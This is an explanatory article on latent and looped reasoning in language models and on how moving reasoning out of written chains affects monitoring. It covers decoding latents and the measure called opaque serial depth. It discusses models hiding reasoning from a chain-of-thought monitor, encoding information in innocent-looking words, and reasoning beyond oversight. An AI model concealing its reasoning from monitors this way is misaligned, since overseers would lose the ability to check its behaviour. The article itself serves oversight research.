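Results on school arithmetic are more favourable to latents. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained with CODI still got about 30% of GSM8K right with no latent steps. They call this shortcut behaviour. But the same Llama gets about 29% when trained on answers alone, so the 30% may be what it can do in one pass. CODI scored at least 20 points higher with latent steps, so part of its accuracy did depend on them.

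CoLaR trains its latents to match compressed pieces of the written chain, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to nearly zero without those latents. Cui and colleagues see a trade-off in which closer guidance makes a model rely on its latents but leaves them less room to hold alternatives. They also found that a latent can hold several candidates for a step, but that the models dropped some too early for this to count as a proper breadth-first search.

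More varied training data doesn't obviously help. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which neither Coconut nor CODI benefited from training on several valid reasoning chains for the same question.

### Decoding LOTUS's latents

LOTUS should be the easiest of these models to read, because its training pushes each latent position towards one token of the written chain. Fan and colleagues applied the 3-billion-parameter model's output layer to its finished latents on the GSM8K test questions. The expected token ranked first 70.9% of the time and in the top five 85.8% of the time.

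They also looked for steps that the reference solution didn't contain. For each question, they took a different valid chain and picked out the numbers that appeared only in that chain. In one example, both chains reach 108, but the alternative goes through 24 and 18. Such numbers were among the top five tokens somewhere in the latents 64.0% of the time, and were the top token 15.3% of the time.

The 64% is less impressive than it sounds because a number has up to 750 chances to appear, with five tokens at each of 150 latent positions. Fan and colleagues give no matching rate for random numbers, but they do show that the alternatives are present at low probability. At its strongest position, a number from the reference chain typically had a probability of about 93%, compared with 1.4% for one from the alternative chain and 0.03% for a random one.

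None of this proves that the answer comes from the steps people can decode. LOTUS answers from its full hidden states, which can hold much more than the output layer shows. When the team trained a version on answers alone, it still got 63.3% of GSM8K right, even though the expected token ranked first only 9.4% of the time, so most of the model's accuracy evidently doesn't require readable hidden states.

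Patching could show whether the model computes with the steps that people can read in its latents. In the pen problem, researchers could change the latents that decode to 36 so that they decode to 40. If the model then answered 8, the readable step would be part of the computation.

### Ouro's predictions after each loop

Ouro can give an answer after any of its loops, so its developers, Zhu, Wang and colleagues, compared those early answers with the final one. The task was to judge whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. For an ordinary reasoning model, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning, which suggests that the written reasoning mostly justified a decision the model had already made. Ouro's answers, however, often changed from one loop to the next, which the developers take as a sign that the later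 loops contribute to the decision.

That is reasonable evidence that the loops do something, but it doesn't show what they do. Perfect agreement between loops wouldn't show this either. Training pushes every loop to predict the same next token, so early and late answers should often match regardless of what the loops between them compute. A "yes" after the second loop is a prediction of the final answer and doesn't include the reasons for it.

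Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make the general point that a readable hidden state shows only part of a computation at one moment. Written chains often show more of the computation because models learned to write them from human explanations.

### What a written chain reveals

A written chain can still misstate how the model reached its answer or leave out the real reason, and training could in principle teach a model to hide information in innocent-looking words. But when a model can't solve a problem without its chain, it has to write some of the working there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models struggled to solve such problems while hiding their reasoning from a monitor, a second system that checks the chain for signs of trouble.

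This protection depends on how much a model can do between one readable token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call that amount *opaque serial depth*. They treat the whole run as one large circuit, mark the points that people can read, and measure the longest computation between them:

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_{u}\ \mathrm{Depth}(f^{u}).$$

Here $u$ is a readable point and $f^u$ is the computation that produces it from earlier readable points. Depth counts the simple operations that must happen in sequence, so adding eight numbers in pairs has a depth of three. The minimum depth is hard to find, so researchers calculate an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, this bound ranges from 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

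### An ordinary, a looped and a latent-step model

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the size of a hidden state and $S$ is the length of the text in tokens. Take an imaginary model with 60 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Looping the whole stack multiplies this by the number of loops, and latent steps multiply it by the number of steps.

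| Design | Reasoning | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 written tokens | 4,920 |
| Looped four times | 1,000 written tokens | 19,680 |
| Latent steps | 1,000 latents, then the answer | 4,920,000 |

A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, because it may have fewer layers to repeat. CODI's six latents also add little depth. The concern is future models that might take thousands of latent steps. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000.

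The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model learned its meaning in pretraining and later training hasn't turned it into a code for something else. Coconut's latents and blended tokens both fail this test. The rule lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins, but it doesn't account for how the model turns out, so a chain still counts as readable after reinforcement learning has made it unintelligible, and a blend is excluded even if it behaves almost exactly like one token.

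The depth also measures how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, not how much it does. Deng, Choi and Shieber deleted the written steps during training, which removed all the reasoning a person could have read but left the depth unchanged.

### Speed against oversight

The main argument for latent steps is speed. Hao and colleagues argue that most words in a chain only keep the text fluent, yet each takes about as much computation as a word that settles a difficult step. Coconut used about 8 tokens and latents per GSM8K problem instead of 25 tokens, though with lower accuracy. LOTUS's thinking phase was several times as fast as a written chain at nearly the same accuracy. If these savings carried over to chains of many thousands of tokens, they would be worth a lot of money.

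A company that moves its model's reasoning from writing into hidden states gives up one of the few practical ways to check what the model is doing. Decoding those states may restore some of this ability. Sheffield and colleagues think decoding is worth pursuing, but they doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought and expect it to work less well as models grow.

The issue now extends beyond small research models. In its own tests, OpenAI found the chains of thought of GPT-6 Astra substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models, and some press reports describe Astra as a looped model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether depth made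 its chains harder to monitor. They want developers to publish the opaque serial depth of their models, along with direct tests of how much a monitor can learn from the chain.
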